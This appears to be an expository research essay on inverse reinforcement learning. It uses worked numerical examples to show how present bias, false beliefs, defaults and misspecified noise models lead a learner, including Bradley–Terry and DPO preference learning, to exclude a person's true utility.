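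In an example from the 1999 article, the learner would conclude that you least want to see the film you like most. You have to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The films, in order, are a mediocre one, a good one, a great one and one with Johnny Depp, and they are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to you. The report is worth the same whenever you write it, so you should write it on the first Saturday. But if you are naive and give the future half weight, you lose 3 by missing the mediocre film today and seem to lose only 2.5 by missing the good one next week, so you put the report off. You put it off again the next week, when the comparison is 5 against 4, and the week after, when it is 8 against 6.5. You end up missing the film you most wanted to see.

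If a learner doesn't know your taste in films and assumes that you maximise utility, it keeps only the utilities under which the Depp film is worth no more than any of the others.

A person who foresees her own bias does better, but the learner still infers the wrong utility. O'Donoghue and Rabin's sophisticated person has the same bias but predicts her own behaviour correctly, so she writes the report on the second Saturday and misses only the good film. This is still a strict mistake by her long-run utility, because she could have missed the mediocre film instead. The learner infers from her choice that the good film is the worst of the four.

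### A walk to a closed café

False beliefs can also rule out the true utility. Steinhardt and Evans mention a person who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed will attribute the trip to something else, such as a liking for walks.

Suppose a coffee is worth 3 to her, the walk there and back is worth −1, and staying at home is worth 0. She thinks the café is open, so she expects 3 − 1 = 2 and sets off. She finds the door locked and goes home with −1.

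Let v be the value of the coffee and w the value of the walk. The learner knows the café is closed and assumes that the demonstrator knows this too. On that assumption, she went out expecting no coffee, so the walk must have been at least as good to her as staying in. The learner therefore keeps exactly the pairs (v, w) with w ≥ 0, which excludes the true pair, (3, −1).

The learner has learned nothing about coffee, because v can still take any value, including 3. But it has drawn a definite and false conclusion about walking. An assistant that relied on this result might suggest walking to someone who would have welcomed a delivery.

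The learner's conclusion about v should depend on what the demonstrator believed. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, treat a similar case in which a diner's route might lead to a noodle shop that is closed. If the diner firmly believed the shop was open, the route is good evidence that they like noodles. If they knew it was closed, the route fits equally well however much they value noodles.

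The learner, rather than the demonstrator, may hold the false belief. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that records of real decisions often lack something the decision-maker could see. Suppose a doctor lowers a dose because the patient looks confused, but nobody records the confusion in the file. The decision was reasonable given what the doctor knew. A learner that sees only the file would judge it a mistake under any utility that gives the patient's recovery its proper weight, so it rules out the doctor's true utility. An observed strict mistake is therefore sufficient, but not necessary, to exclude the true utility from the set of a learner that assumes exact maximisation. The learner excludes the true utility whenever that utility, under the learner's model, does not produce the recorded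 behaviour.

### Why more choices of the same kind don't help

Write S₁ for the set of utilities that fit the first observation, S₂ for those that fit the second, and so on. After n observations the learner is left with the utilities that fit all of them:

Fₙ = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ.

The next observation keeps only the utilities in Fₙ that are also in Sₙ₊₁, so Fₙ₊₁ = Fₙ ∩ Sₙ₊₁. A utility missing from Fₙ is therefore missing from Fₙ₊₁ too, and if the first observation rules out U*, later observations cannot restore it.

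Alice's second wait requires R ≤ 1.1, since she has less to gain from working by then. The third requires R ≤ 1.2, and the eighth R ≤ 1.7. Her first wait already implied all of these bounds, so observing more waits doesn't change the set, which still excludes 5.

Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A learner can predict this person's next cigarette very accurately and still be wrong about what they value. If a bias keeps someone from an option they prefer, each new day looks like further evidence that they don't want it.

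New environments don't help either. When Alice was rational, offers at different work costs narrowed the possible values of R toward 5. Suppose an experimenter makes such offers to the present-biased Alice, varying the cost of working, c, and recording only whether she works on day 1.

With b = 0.5, she waits whenever (1 − b)c > 0.1b, which means whenever c > 0.1. She waits at a cost of 3, so the learner concludes that R ≤ 3. She also waits at 0.5 and at 0.2, which lowers the limit to 0.2. At 0.09 she works on the first day, so the learner concludes that R ≥ 0.09. With further tests, the experimenter can close in on R = 0.1 to any precision.

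That number is 0.1b/(1 − b), the cost at which the temptation to postpone balances a day's delay, and it doesn't depend on the paper. The experiment measures Alice's impatience very precisely, but the learner records the result as the value of her paper, when the true value is 50 times as high.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) has a result in which both kinds of error appear. The learner chooses the conditions under which an expert demonstrates a task, such as the friction of the objects a robot handles. It first tries each set of conditions in turn, then picks those likely to reveal the most about the parts of the reward it knows least. The paper measures how much true reward the learner loses when it acts on its estimate in the worst of the available conditions. If the expert behaves as the learner assumes, this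 loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

The paper then considers an expert who is slightly mistaken about the goal, so the demonstrations come from a reward near the true one. The bound on the loss now has two terms. The first still shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The second is how far the expert falls short of optimal under the true reward, and the paper notes that "no amount of demonstrations removes this bias."

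A shrinking set therefore doesn't show that the learner is getting closer to the truth. Kim and colleagues show that a new demonstrator must make the set strictly smaller if they spend a large enough share of their time, relative to the shortfall the learner allows them, in situations that no earlier demonstrator visited. But we still have to assume that the true reward remains in the smaller set.

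The true utility stays excluded as long as f is unchanged and the observation that ruled it out stays in the record, however much more data of the same kind is added. Changing f can bring it back. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that for any reward and any behaviour, some rule of choice leads from the reward to the behaviour. A learner that can change its model can therefore return any utility to the set, for example by building in present bias, as *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) does.

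### Biases that leave the truth in the set

A person can have a bias without showing it in any observed choice. When b was 0.95 and Alice had only the short paper to write, she worked on day 1, as a rational person would. The learner therefore keeps every R of at least 1, including 5. With these numbers, the bias changes what she does only if b is below 10/11, or about 0.91.

Whether a bias rules out the true utility depends on when the person chooses, as well as on how strong the bias is. In an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin, a person chooses between seven hours of an unpleasant activity on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. On February 1, practically everyone would choose the seven hours, but when April 1 arrives, most would put it off. The bias is also present in February, but both dates are then in the future, so it shrinks both costs by the same factor and doesn't change their order.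 A learner that assumes the person weighs the two dates equally will correctly infer from her February choice that she finds eight hours worse than seven. If it records her April choice instead, it will discard every utility under which eight hours is worse than seven, including her true one.

Asking for a different kind of feedback can also avoid a bias. A person who misunderstands how the world responds to her actions will plan badly, so her demonstrations will mislead. But if we show her two completed sequences of events and ask which she prefers, she doesn't have to predict anything, so the misunderstanding doesn't affect her answer. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) makes this observation and suggests that a robot that recognises such a case could choose to learn from the kind of feedback the bias doesn't affect.

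If we asked the woman with the closed café to choose between a walk to a locked door and an afternoon at home, she would correctly choose home. Taken on its own, that choice would give the learner sound evidence that w ≤ 0.

The comparison is a good observation, but it can't correct the error if her actual walk is already in the record. The walk requires w ≥ 0 and the comparison requires w ≤ 0, so only w = 0 satisfies both. The learner then wrongly infers that she is exactly indifferent to walking.

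### Exclusion up to equivalence

So far U* has been one exact function. Under that definition, exclusion would be far too common, because a learner can rule out the exact utility and still have everything it needs.

A wrong noise level is the clearest example. A shopper can buy an apple, worth 3 to her, for one euro, worth 1 to her, so buying is better by 2. If she is Boltzmann-noisy with β = 1, she buys 88% of the time. The learner correctly assumes Boltzmann noise but believes that β = 2. At that noise level, buying 88% of the time corresponds to a difference of 1. The learner therefore keeps every utility under which the apple is worth 1 more than the euro, and rules out the true utility, under which it is worth 2 more.

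But the set does contain the pair 1.5 and 0.5, which is the true utility divided by two. This pair leads to the same purchase as the true utility at every price, so the set loses nothing of practical importance. Villin and colleagues note the same result in their sequential setting, where an expert with a different noise level behaves exactly like one with the assumed level and a rescaled reward.

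We therefore need to ask whether the set contains anything equivalent to U*, and this depends on what the learner will use the utility for. Skalse and Abate work mainly with two standards. Under the looser one, two rewards are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in a given environment. Under the stricter one, they must also rank all other policies in the same order. (A wrong β satisfies even the stricter standard.) For a given standard, there are three possibilities:

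- Every utility in the set is equivalent to U*. The learner can pick any of them.
- Some are equivalent to U* and some are not. The true utility is unidentified.
- None is equivalent to U*. The true utility is excluded.

Alice's first wait falls under the third heading. In her original problem, every R above 1.8 has the same optimal policy, which is to work on any day when the paper is still unwritten. A learner that settled on R = 50 would therefore give her good advice about when to work. But the learner has kept only values of 1 or less. Under most of these, she should never write the paper, and at exactly 1 she is indifferent between writing it on day 1 and not writing it.

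The learner can recover a rescaled copy of the true utility only if that copy is among the utilities it considers. Suppose it fixes the value of a euro at 1 in advance, as an economist might. With β = 2, it would conclude that the apple is worth exactly 2. At a price of 2.50 euros, it would advise the shopper not to buy the apple, even though she would gain from it. The data and the behavioural model are the same as before, but the true utility is now excluded under both standards.

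Similarly, what the learner infers from Alice's wait depends on what it assumes. We assumed it knew that waiting has no immediate effect on her utility. If it treats this as unknown, it can keep R = 5 and suppose that she gains 0.1 utility from each day of waiting, just enough to make up for the delay. This is much closer to the truth than R ≤ 1, but still not equivalent to it, because it makes all nine days equally good for writing the paper, when the first is actually best.

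Some purposes don't require the true utility. As Skalse and Abate note, a designer who only wants a machine to imitate the demonstrator needs a reward that reproduces her behaviour, whether or not it is what she really cares about. A low R is good enough for predicting that Alice will wait on day 1, but not for deciding whether to help her finish.

### Are these really mistakes?

Thinking takes time and effort, and it may be sensible to save both. Someone who never compares energy tariffs may lose $10 but save herself an evening of reading small print. Researchers in several fields have developed this idea. In one version, called resource rationality, a person does as well as she can with limited computation. If apparent mistakes are good decisions once we count the time and effort of thinking, premise 4 seems to be false, and the true utility should remain in the set.

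But counting the effort of comparing tariffs changes the options the customer chose between. Suppose she would pay $15 to avoid spending an evening on it. Her options were to pay $110 without effort or to pay $100 and lose the evening, and she chose the first, which was better for her. A learner that sees only two prices for identical energy will still conclude that she doesn't mind losing $10. Her choice was rational, but the learner has ruled out her true utility because it assumed that comparing took no effort.

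The learner could add the effort of thinking to its model, but it would then be using a different f, and it would need to know how large that effort is.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) comes close to testing whether an ordinary reward could absorb the cost instead, with f left alone. The researchers generated behaviour from a model of a person with limited attention, in a task that penalises hitting cones or parked cars and rewards reaching the goal. They gave standard IRL the true reward and let it add an auxiliary reward and adjust the discount rate and two kinds of randomness to fit the data. The best policy it found still lacked several key features of the original behaviour.

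Thinking costs don't account for every bias either. Alice knows all the numbers and only has to subtract them. Saying that starting work takes an effort of will that she fails to foresee when she plans for tomorrow would just rename present bias. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that in theory one might redefine many biases as the best use of limited computation in the environments where people evolved, but they think this would be extremely hard in practice. It would also require human goals to roughly match evolution's, which they consider certainly false.

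The objection is correct for some people and some choices, so a learner should take it seriously before calling anyone irrational, but it isn't a reason for the learner to keep its current model.

### The possible cases

A learner can see how many utilities remain in the set, but not whether the true one is among them. Only one of the six combinations of the set's size and whether it contains the true utility is impossible. In the table, "one" means one utility up to equivalence, and the examples all come from Alice's choices about her paper.

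| | One utility left | Many left | None left |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True utility in the set** | Identified. A rational Alice who receives offers at many different work costs: R = 5. | Unidentified. A rational Alice works on day 1: any R of at least 1. | Impossible, since the set would contain the true utility. |
| **True utility not in the set** | Precise and wrong. A present-biased Alice who receives the same offers, with only day 1 on record: R = 0.1. | Vague and wrong. A present-biased Alice waits on day 1: any R of at most 1. | No utility fits. A present-biased Alice waits for eight days and then works on day 9. |

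## What happens when the model allows for random error

If a model assumes exact maximisation, a single strict mistake rules out the true utility. Most researchers instead assume noisy maximisation, which gives every available action a probability above zero. If Alice is Boltzmann-noisy with β = 1 and her R is 5, she waits on day 1 about 48% of the time, so one wait is no reason to discard R = 5. Under this model, no finite record of choices can reduce the probability of any utility to exactly zero. One could therefore object that only an unrealistically strict model excludes the true utility.

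When the model allows for random error, no single choice can rule out the true utility. But the learner gives more weight to utilities that predict the choices better, and if the demonstrator has a systematic bias, a false utility can keep predicting better than the true one no matter how long the learner watches.

### A preselected sandwich

Suppose a woman orders lunch every day through an app that offers soup or a sandwich. Soup gives her 1 more unit of utility than the sandwich. If she were Boltzmann-noisy with β = 1, she would order soup 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 73% of the time. But the app preselects the sandwich, and she often leaves the order as it is, so she gets soup on only 30% of days. The learner assumes β = 1 and ignores the preselection.

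Let g be the value of soup minus the value of the sandwich. The learner's model predicts soup with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), which equals 30% when

g = ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ −0.85.

The learner therefore settles on a utility that ranks the sandwich above the soup.

To see how fast this happens, compare the true gap of 1 with the false gap of −0.85. By Bayes' rule, each lunch multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what she ordered. When she orders soup, the odds move towards the truth by a factor of 0.73/0.30, or about 2.4. When she orders a sandwich, they move away from it by a factor of 0.70/0.27, or about 2.6. The two factors are similar, but sandwich days are more than twice as common. In logarithms, the average daily movement against the truth is

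0.3 ln(0.30/0.73) + 0.7 ln(0.70/0.27) ≈ 0.40.

The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. If the learner starts with even odds and the demonstrator orders soup on 3 of the first 10 days, the odds against the true utility are 56 to 1. If she orders it on 30 of the first 100 days, they are about 3 × 10¹⁷ to 1. At the same rate, a learner that started with odds of a million to one in favour of the true utility would be at even odds after about five weeks.

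The sum above is an example of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(a) is the real frequency of each choice a, and q(a) is the probability a model gives it, the divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)), with the sum over all choices.

It is zero if the predictions match the real frequencies and positive otherwise. The pseudo-true utility minimizes it. Here the minimum is zero, because a single gap can match any single frequency.

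The learner gets the ranking wrong as well as the size of the gap. Any utility that ranks soup equal to or above the sandwich predicts that the demonstrator will choose soup at least half the time. Of these utilities, indifference fits the demonstrator's choices best, but its log-likelihood still falls behind that of the pseudo-true utility by about 0.08 nats a day. After 100 days, the likelihood ratio is about 3,700 to 1 against indifference. With a broad prior, the learner estimates the gap at −0.85, with a standard deviation that shrinks from about 0.22 after 100 days to 0.02 after 10,000.

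One advantage of allowing for noise is that the learner can still recover if the data change. Suppose the app stops preselecting anything and she orders soup on 73 of the next 100 days. She has now ordered soup on 103 of 200 days, and the learner's estimate of the gap rises to 0.06. That is much better than −0.85, but after 100 unbiased choices it still implies that she hardly cares which lunch she gets.

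### The general result

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed what happens to the posterior, meaning a Bayesian learner's probabilities after seeing the data, when every available hypothesis is wrong. Under certain conditions, it ends up confined to the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the real process. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to much richer models, assuming independent observations, a prior that gives enough weight to hypotheses near the best-fitting one, and a limit on the model's complexity.

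Independence is a poor assumption for someone like Alice, whose options today depend on whether she worked yesterday. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) replaces it with the weaker condition that the average log-likelihood of each hypothesis converges over time. Under some further conditions on the prior, the posterior density of a hypothesis shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to its divergence per observation minus that of the best available hypothesis. In the lunch example, the rate for the true utility is 0.40 − 0 = 0.40.

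Several utilities can tie for the smallest divergence. Kaido and Molinari (2024), in *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification*, define a pseudo-true set that contains all the minimisers, which generalises a definition from White's work in 1982. (They also warn that a learner who ignores misspecification can end up with a misleadingly small set.)

When several hypotheses tie for the best fit, the posterior may never settle down among them, as an example from Berk shows. The same thing happens with lunches if the woman orders soup with probability one half and the learner considers only two gaps, 1 and −1. Each soup order multiplies the odds in favour of soup by e, and each sandwich order divides them by e, so the odds drift at random. After 100 days, 55 soups and 45 sandwiches would not be unusual, but the learner would then be 22,000 to 1 in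 favour of soup, even though both hypotheses are equally wrong.

### Odds that never move

When two utilities are unidentified relative to each other, any given choice has the same probability under both. Each observation therefore multiplies the odds between them by 1, so the odds stay at their prior value.

The Alice who loves writing and the Alice who wants a finished paper are such a pair. Changing one into the other adds the same amount to the value of working and of waiting in any given state, and Boltzmann choice depends only on the difference between those values. Watching her work or wait therefore leaves the learner's odds between the two unchanged, and a different choice, such as her reply to the ghostwriter, could still shift them. In the lunch example, by contrast, the learner would need evidence strong enough to overcome odds of 10¹⁷ to 1.

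Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives a result that connects the two failures. In Xing's model, the log odds of choosing one option over another are

η + βΔ,

where Δ is the true difference in value, β measures how much attention the person pays to it, and η is a default tendency towards one option. The lunch data require η + βΔ = −0.85. A gap of −0.85 with no default tendency satisfies this if β = 1, but so does the true gap of 1 with a tendency of −1.85 towards the sandwich. A learner that allowed for an unknown η would keep the true gap, and would never be able to tell from these orders which explanation was right. The same data that exclude the truth under the simple model leave it unidentified under the more flexible one.

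Random error can slow learning without ruling out the true utility or leaving it undetermined. Suppose a person is Boltzmann-noisy, and the learner wants to know whether she values A above B by 1 or B above A by 1. At β = 1, each choice adds about 0.46 nats of evidence for the true utility on average. At β = 0.1, it adds only 0.005, so the learner needs nearly a hundred times as many choices, but it eventually gets the right answer.

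### When every majority is right

In the lunch example, the woman usually orders the option she likes less. But the pseudo-true utility can reverse a ranking even when people choose the better option most of the time in every comparison.

Xing shows this for the Bradley–Terry model, which developers commonly use to train language models on human ratings. It gives each answer a score and applies the logistic formula to the difference between two scores, as in the lunch example. Suppose three answers, A, B and C, are worth 2, 1 and 0. Raters easily see that B is better than C, but A's advantages over the other two are hard to notice. At one of Xing's noise levels, raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60%, and B to C 88%.

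Most raters are correct about each of the three pairs. But when every pair comes up equally often, the fitted scores rank the answers by the share of comparisons they win overall. A wins 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 64% because raters prefer it to C by a wide margin. The model therefore ranks B above A and predicts that raters will prefer A to B only 47% of the time.

Assuming the wrong noise level was harmless earlier because the noise was the same for every choice, so the error only rescaled the utility. Here the noise differs between comparisons. The learner attributes that difference to the answers' values, and rescaling can't correct the mistake. If raters split evenly between two answers, the answers might be about equally good, or one might be much better in a way that raters rarely notice. Xing points out that the second case matters most for safety, since raters are likely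 to misjudge a fluent answer with a subtle and serious flaw.

The outcome also depends on which questions the learner asks. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model minimises the KL divergence averaged over pairs, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. In Xing's example, if A and B came up one and a half times as often as each of the other pairs, the model would again rank A first, even though the raters' opinions and habits hadn't changed. If the model is right, changing the mix of questions can't change the conclusion about what people value.

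Using the wrong model of the utility has a similar effect to using the wrong model of the person. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) studies direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. The analysis assumes that raters follow the logistic model perfectly. But the language model usually can't represent the true reward, so training settles on the closest reward it can represent. Which reward is closest again depends on how often each pair appears, and that reward can reverse the raters' preferences.

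### Alice's nine days again

Steinhardt and Evans simulated what a noisy model infers from procrastination. Alice waits until the ninth and last day to do her task, and two learners that aren't given R observe her.

The first learner uses the "Optimal" model, in which Alice maximises her utility apart from Boltzmann noise of unknown size. The second uses the "Possibly Discounting" model, which also allows Alice to be a hyperbolic discounter, someone much more impatient about delays in the near future than about equal delays later on. After each day, each learner updates its beliefs about R and all its other unknowns together.

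After the demonstrator has waited six days, the Optimal learner is very confident that R is less than 1, which means the task isn't worth the effort to her. The Possibly Discounting learner never becomes confident of this, because discounting could also explain the waiting.

The earlier figures for Alice show where the confidence comes from. Suppose she makes few random errors, with β = 10. If R is 5, working beats waiting by 0.1 each day, so she waits 27% of the time. If R is 0, she almost always waits. Six waits in a row therefore favour R = 0 over R = 5 by about 2,600 to 1. If she makes more random errors, with β = 1, the ratio is still about 19 to 1.

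When Alice does the task on the last day, the Optimal learner's estimate of R jumps back to roughly what it was before any observations. Steinhardt and Evans explain that the learner now attributes the whole sequence to a high level of noise. With little noise, no value of R explains the sequence well. At β = 10, an Alice with R = 0 would work on day 9 about once in 65 million times, and an Alice with R = 5 would wait eight days about once in 37,000 times. More noise makes the sequence less surprising but weakens the link between R and what Alice does, and at β = 0 her choices carry no information about R.

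Returning to the prior is better than being confidently wrong, but the learner still hasn't learned what Alice wants. Her behaviour was quite regular, and the learner has treated it as random. If she gets another paper to write, the learner will expect her to start on the first day half the time, when in fact she will wait again. The return to the prior also comes late, so an assistant that had to decide on day 6 whether to keep her afternoon free for writing would have acted on the belief that she didn't care about the paper.

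Given a long enough record, a learner watching the lunches will still rule out the true ranking even if it also has to infer the noise level, β. No β of zero or more makes a person choose the better option less than half the time, so the true ranking fits best at β = 0, which predicts soup on 50% of days. This reduces the loss from 0.40 nats a day to 0.08, so the odds against the true ranking grow more slowly, but they still grow without limit.

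### What the pseudo-true utility is good for

The pseudo-true utility is useful for predicting the same behaviour under the same conditions. A kitchen deciding how many sandwiches to make for the app's customers should use the gap of −0.85, which gives the right number on average. If it used the true gap, it would make too few.

The learner's model is much less reliable when conditions change. If the app preselected soup instead, and the default had an equally strong pull, the woman would order soup about 95% of the time, but the learner would still predict 30%. Someone who wanted to bring her the lunch she would enjoy more should bring soup.

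A wrong account of a person's values can predict their behaviour better than a nearly correct one. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal, but is slightly wrong about how the person plans, could easily do worse. If these are the only two models considered, more data of this kind will favour the first.

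Economists face the same question whenever they estimate a model they don't fully believe. Kaido and Molinari answer that all models are approximations, so in practice researchers often estimate pseudo-true values, and they should at least measure the statistical uncertainty correctly. That is reasonable, but measuring the uncertainty shows only how precisely we know the pseudo-true value, not how far it is from the true one.

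Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, ask when a decision-maker should treat the true and pseudo-true parameters as the same. They assume the decision-maker knows the real frequencies exactly, which removes sampling error. They study models with more observed quantities than parameters, so usually no parameter value fits all the quantities. They measure fit by a weighted squared distance rather than the KL divergence, but the problem is the same.

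Andrews and colleagues find that a Bayesian's beliefs concentrate on the pseudo-true value if she is convinced in advance that the model's errors are negligible and that much larger errors are extremely unlikely. Even if the data show that the model fits badly, she must still believe that its errors are as small as the data allow. If she gives even a tiny probability to a broad range of larger errors, a bad fit makes her beliefs spread out again, and where they end up depends on which errors she considered possible. Andrews and colleagues conclude that pseudo-true values matter for decisions only in special cases.

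A confidence interval for the true parameter can be constructed without assuming an upper limit on the model's error. The error has two parts, one that worsens the fit and one that shifts the estimate without affecting the fit. If errors are equally likely to point in any direction, after suitable weighting, the size of the first part is a guide to the size of the second. The interval is therefore centred on the pseudo-true value and widens as the fit gets worse. Averaged over the decision-maker's prior beliefs, it contains the true value at the rate given by its confidence level.

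I doubt this helps much with systematic biases, because they don't point in random directions. Xing considers raters who favour concise answers or familiar formats. If this preference adds a fixed bonus to each answer's score, a Bradley–Terry model fits the ratings perfectly but recovers each answer's true value plus its bonus. The whole error is then in the hidden part. With no visible misfit, the interval shrinks to a single point, which gives the wrong difference in value for any two answers whose bonuses differ.

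## Whether the data can show that the true utility has been lost

When Alice waits on day 1, a learner that assumes exact maximisation rules out the true value of her paper, but the data do not yet show the error. Every R of at most 1 remains possible, and her next seven waits are consistent with all of these values. Then on day 9 she writes the paper. Eight days of delay have lowered her payoff by 0.8, so working brings her R − 0.8 − 1, and an exact maximiser works only if that is at least 0. This requires R ≥ 1.8, but her first wait required R ≤ 1, so no value of R fits both choices.

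The data can show that the true utility has been ruled out only when no utility fits the behaviour, because a wrong utility that fits hides the problem. For eight days, some utilities fit Alice's behaviour, though all of them were wrong, and on the ninth day none fit.

### What an empty set proves

A correct model always keeps the true utility in the set, so an empty set proves that the learner has assumed something false, though not necessarily that Alice is unbiased. The learner may have the wrong figure for how much a day's delay lowers her utility, or the paper may have become more important to her during those nine days. An empty set also gives no estimate of R.

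The contradiction appears only if the paper is worth enough to Alice. With b = 0.5, she works on the last day only if −1 + 0.5(R − 0.8) ≥ 0, which means R ≥ 2.8. If her true R were 2, she would wait on day 9 as well, although working would still bring her 0.2. The learner would then see nine waits, all consistent with R ≤ 1, so it would find no contradiction and could not detect the bias that made her lose the paper.

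### A shopper who passes every test

Economists have studied this problem most thoroughly for shoppers. Suppose we know what someone bought on several occasions and at what prices, and we want to know whether any utility function could explain all the purchases. If the shopper bought bundle A when bundle B would have cost no more, an exact maximiser must like A at least as much as B. If B would have cost less, they must like A more, since they could have bought B and spent the change on a little extra.

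These comparisons can form chains, in which A is at least as good as B, B is at least as good as C, and so on down to Z. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, requires that, for any such chain, the shopper never buys Z when A would have cost strictly less.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that this condition is all we need to check. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, gives a modern statement of the theorem. For any finite record of purchases of two or more goods, the following are equivalent:

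- Some utility that increases with every good explains all the purchases.
- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers φₖ and λₖ > 0 for each purchase k such that, for every pair of purchases k and s, φₛ ≤ φₖ + λₖ pₖ·(xₛ − xₖ).

Here xₖ is the bundle bought on occasion k and pₖ the list of prices, and the dot means that we multiply each quantity by its price and add up. We can read φₖ as the utility of the bundle and λₖ as the value of an extra unit of money at the time. If such numbers exist, they give us a utility that fits:

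U(x) = the smallest value of φₖ + λₖ pₖ·(x − xₖ) over all purchases k.

This utility is continuous and concave, so no finite record of purchases can show that a person's utility lacks either property. A computer can also check GARP quickly, in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of purchases.

A shopper with 15 to spend on goods x and y would fail if they bought 8 of x and 5 of y when x costs 1.25 and y costs 1, but 5 of x and 8 of y when the prices are swapped. Each time, the other bundle would have cost only 14.25, so each bundle must be strictly better than the other, which is impossible.

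But the theorem tests only whether a person maximises some utility, not whether that utility serves their interests. Suppose a shopper's normative utility is ln x + ln y, but they always buy as if it were 2 ln x + ln y, perhaps because x is a snack they overrate. With 12 to spend and both prices at 1, they take (8, 4). They would have been better off with (6, 6), since ln 6 + ln 6 ≈ 3.58 and ln 8 + ln 4 ≈ 3.47. Their first purchase therefore rules out the normative utility, along with every utility that ranks bundles in the same order.

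No later purchase will reveal the error. At any prices, this shopper buys the best affordable bundle according to 2 ln x + ln y. That utility therefore stays in the set, and by Afriat's theorem the record always satisfies GARP.

Testing the learner's predictions on held-back data can also fail to reveal the mistake. Suppose the learner considers utilities of the form a ln x + ln y. Someone who maximises such a utility spends a share a/(a + 1) of their money on x. This shopper spent two thirds, so the learner concludes that a = 2. It then correctly predicts that they will buy (4, 4) if the price of x rises to 2. It will predict every other purchase correctly too, although the true a is 1.

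A bias that comes and goes is easier to detect, but only if it combines with the prices to produce contradictory choices. Suppose the shopper gives whichever good is at the front of the shop twice the weight of the other. If the shop puts the more expensive good there, they buy (8, 5) and (5, 8), the two bundles that contradict each other. If it puts the cheaper good there, as shops do with special offers, they buy (10, 4) and (4, 10). Each time, the other bundle would have cost 16.50, more than they had to spend, so there is no contradiction. The display has misled them just as much, and the learner has again ruled out their normative utility.

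### A reward for whatever the person does

Any purchases would pass Afriat's test if it didn't require the utility to increase with every good, because a constant utility explains them all. This requirement is natural in the consumer setting, but few sequential problems have a similar one.

Ruling out constant rewards doesn't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann define a reward that copies the person's policy. The reward is 1 for the action the person takes in a given state and 0 for any other action. This definition works for any fixed deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same state. Armstrong and Mindermann use it in the proof of a more general impossibility result, for people who consider only the immediate reward, but it also works for a far-sighted maximiser. Following the policy gives the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Any departure loses 1 that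 later steps can't recover, so the observed policy is the only optimal one.

So if a learner allows any reward that depends on the state and the action, the rationalisable set of a deterministic policy is never empty. For Alice, the copying reward rewards waiting on each of the first eight days and working on the ninth. The contradiction on day 9 arose only because the observer already knew every number except R. If the observer knows none of the numbers, the contradiction disappears, but the set still excludes her true reward, because waiting on day 1 is strictly suboptimal under it.

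Observing the same person in several environments can make contradictions possible again. In the counting argument of Cao and colleagues, one noisy policy supplied 20 numbers for 30 unknown rewards, while two environments supply 40. If the person didn't choose in the way the learner assumes, probably no single reward will fit both policies. But a single reward will still fit someone who, like the shopper, consistently pursues the wrong one. And if the learner assumes exact maximisation, the copying reward still fits anyone who does the same thing in the same states in both environments, however badly that behaviour suits one of them.

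### Fiona, Giles and the breadth of allowed tastes

Köszegi and Rabin describe two people who choose between payments that depend on the next flip of a fair coin. Giles values a payment at its square root and always gives heads and tails equal weight. Fiona does the same if she hasn't seen any flips. But after six heads in a row, she gives tails a weight of 0.55 and heads 0.45, and after six tails she reverses these weights. She has the gambler's fallacy, the belief that one side is due after a run of the other.

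Suppose that after six heads we offer Giles and Fiona each a choice between two gambles. The first pays $9 on heads and $11 on tails. The second pays $11 on heads and $9.20 on tails. Giles takes the second and Fiona takes the first.

A learner might assume that Fiona knows the coin is fair and cares only about how much money she gets. With a fair coin, $9 on heads and $11 on tails is as good as $11 on heads and $9 on tails, and the second is clearly worse than the gamble she turned down. No utility that increases with money explains her choice, so the set is empty after a single observation.

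A second learner also lets the value of money depend on the coin. It infers that after six heads, a payment on tails is worth about 1.22 times as much to Fiona as the same payment on heads, and that after six tails the opposite is true. Because this fits all her choices, the learner finds no contradiction and attributes them to an unusual preference, even though it too has excluded her true utility, in which money is worth the same either way.

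Attributing the odd taste to Fiona also stops the learner from learning other things about her. Suppose that after six heads, someone with Fiona's belief would rather get blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads than the reverse. After six tails they have the opposite preference, and before any flips they are indifferent between the two bets. If we know about the fallacy, we can infer that they like blueberries better, because both times they choose to get blueberries on the side they think is more likely. Köszegi and Rabin point out that if we allow tastes to depend on the coin, we can't infer anything useful from these choices.

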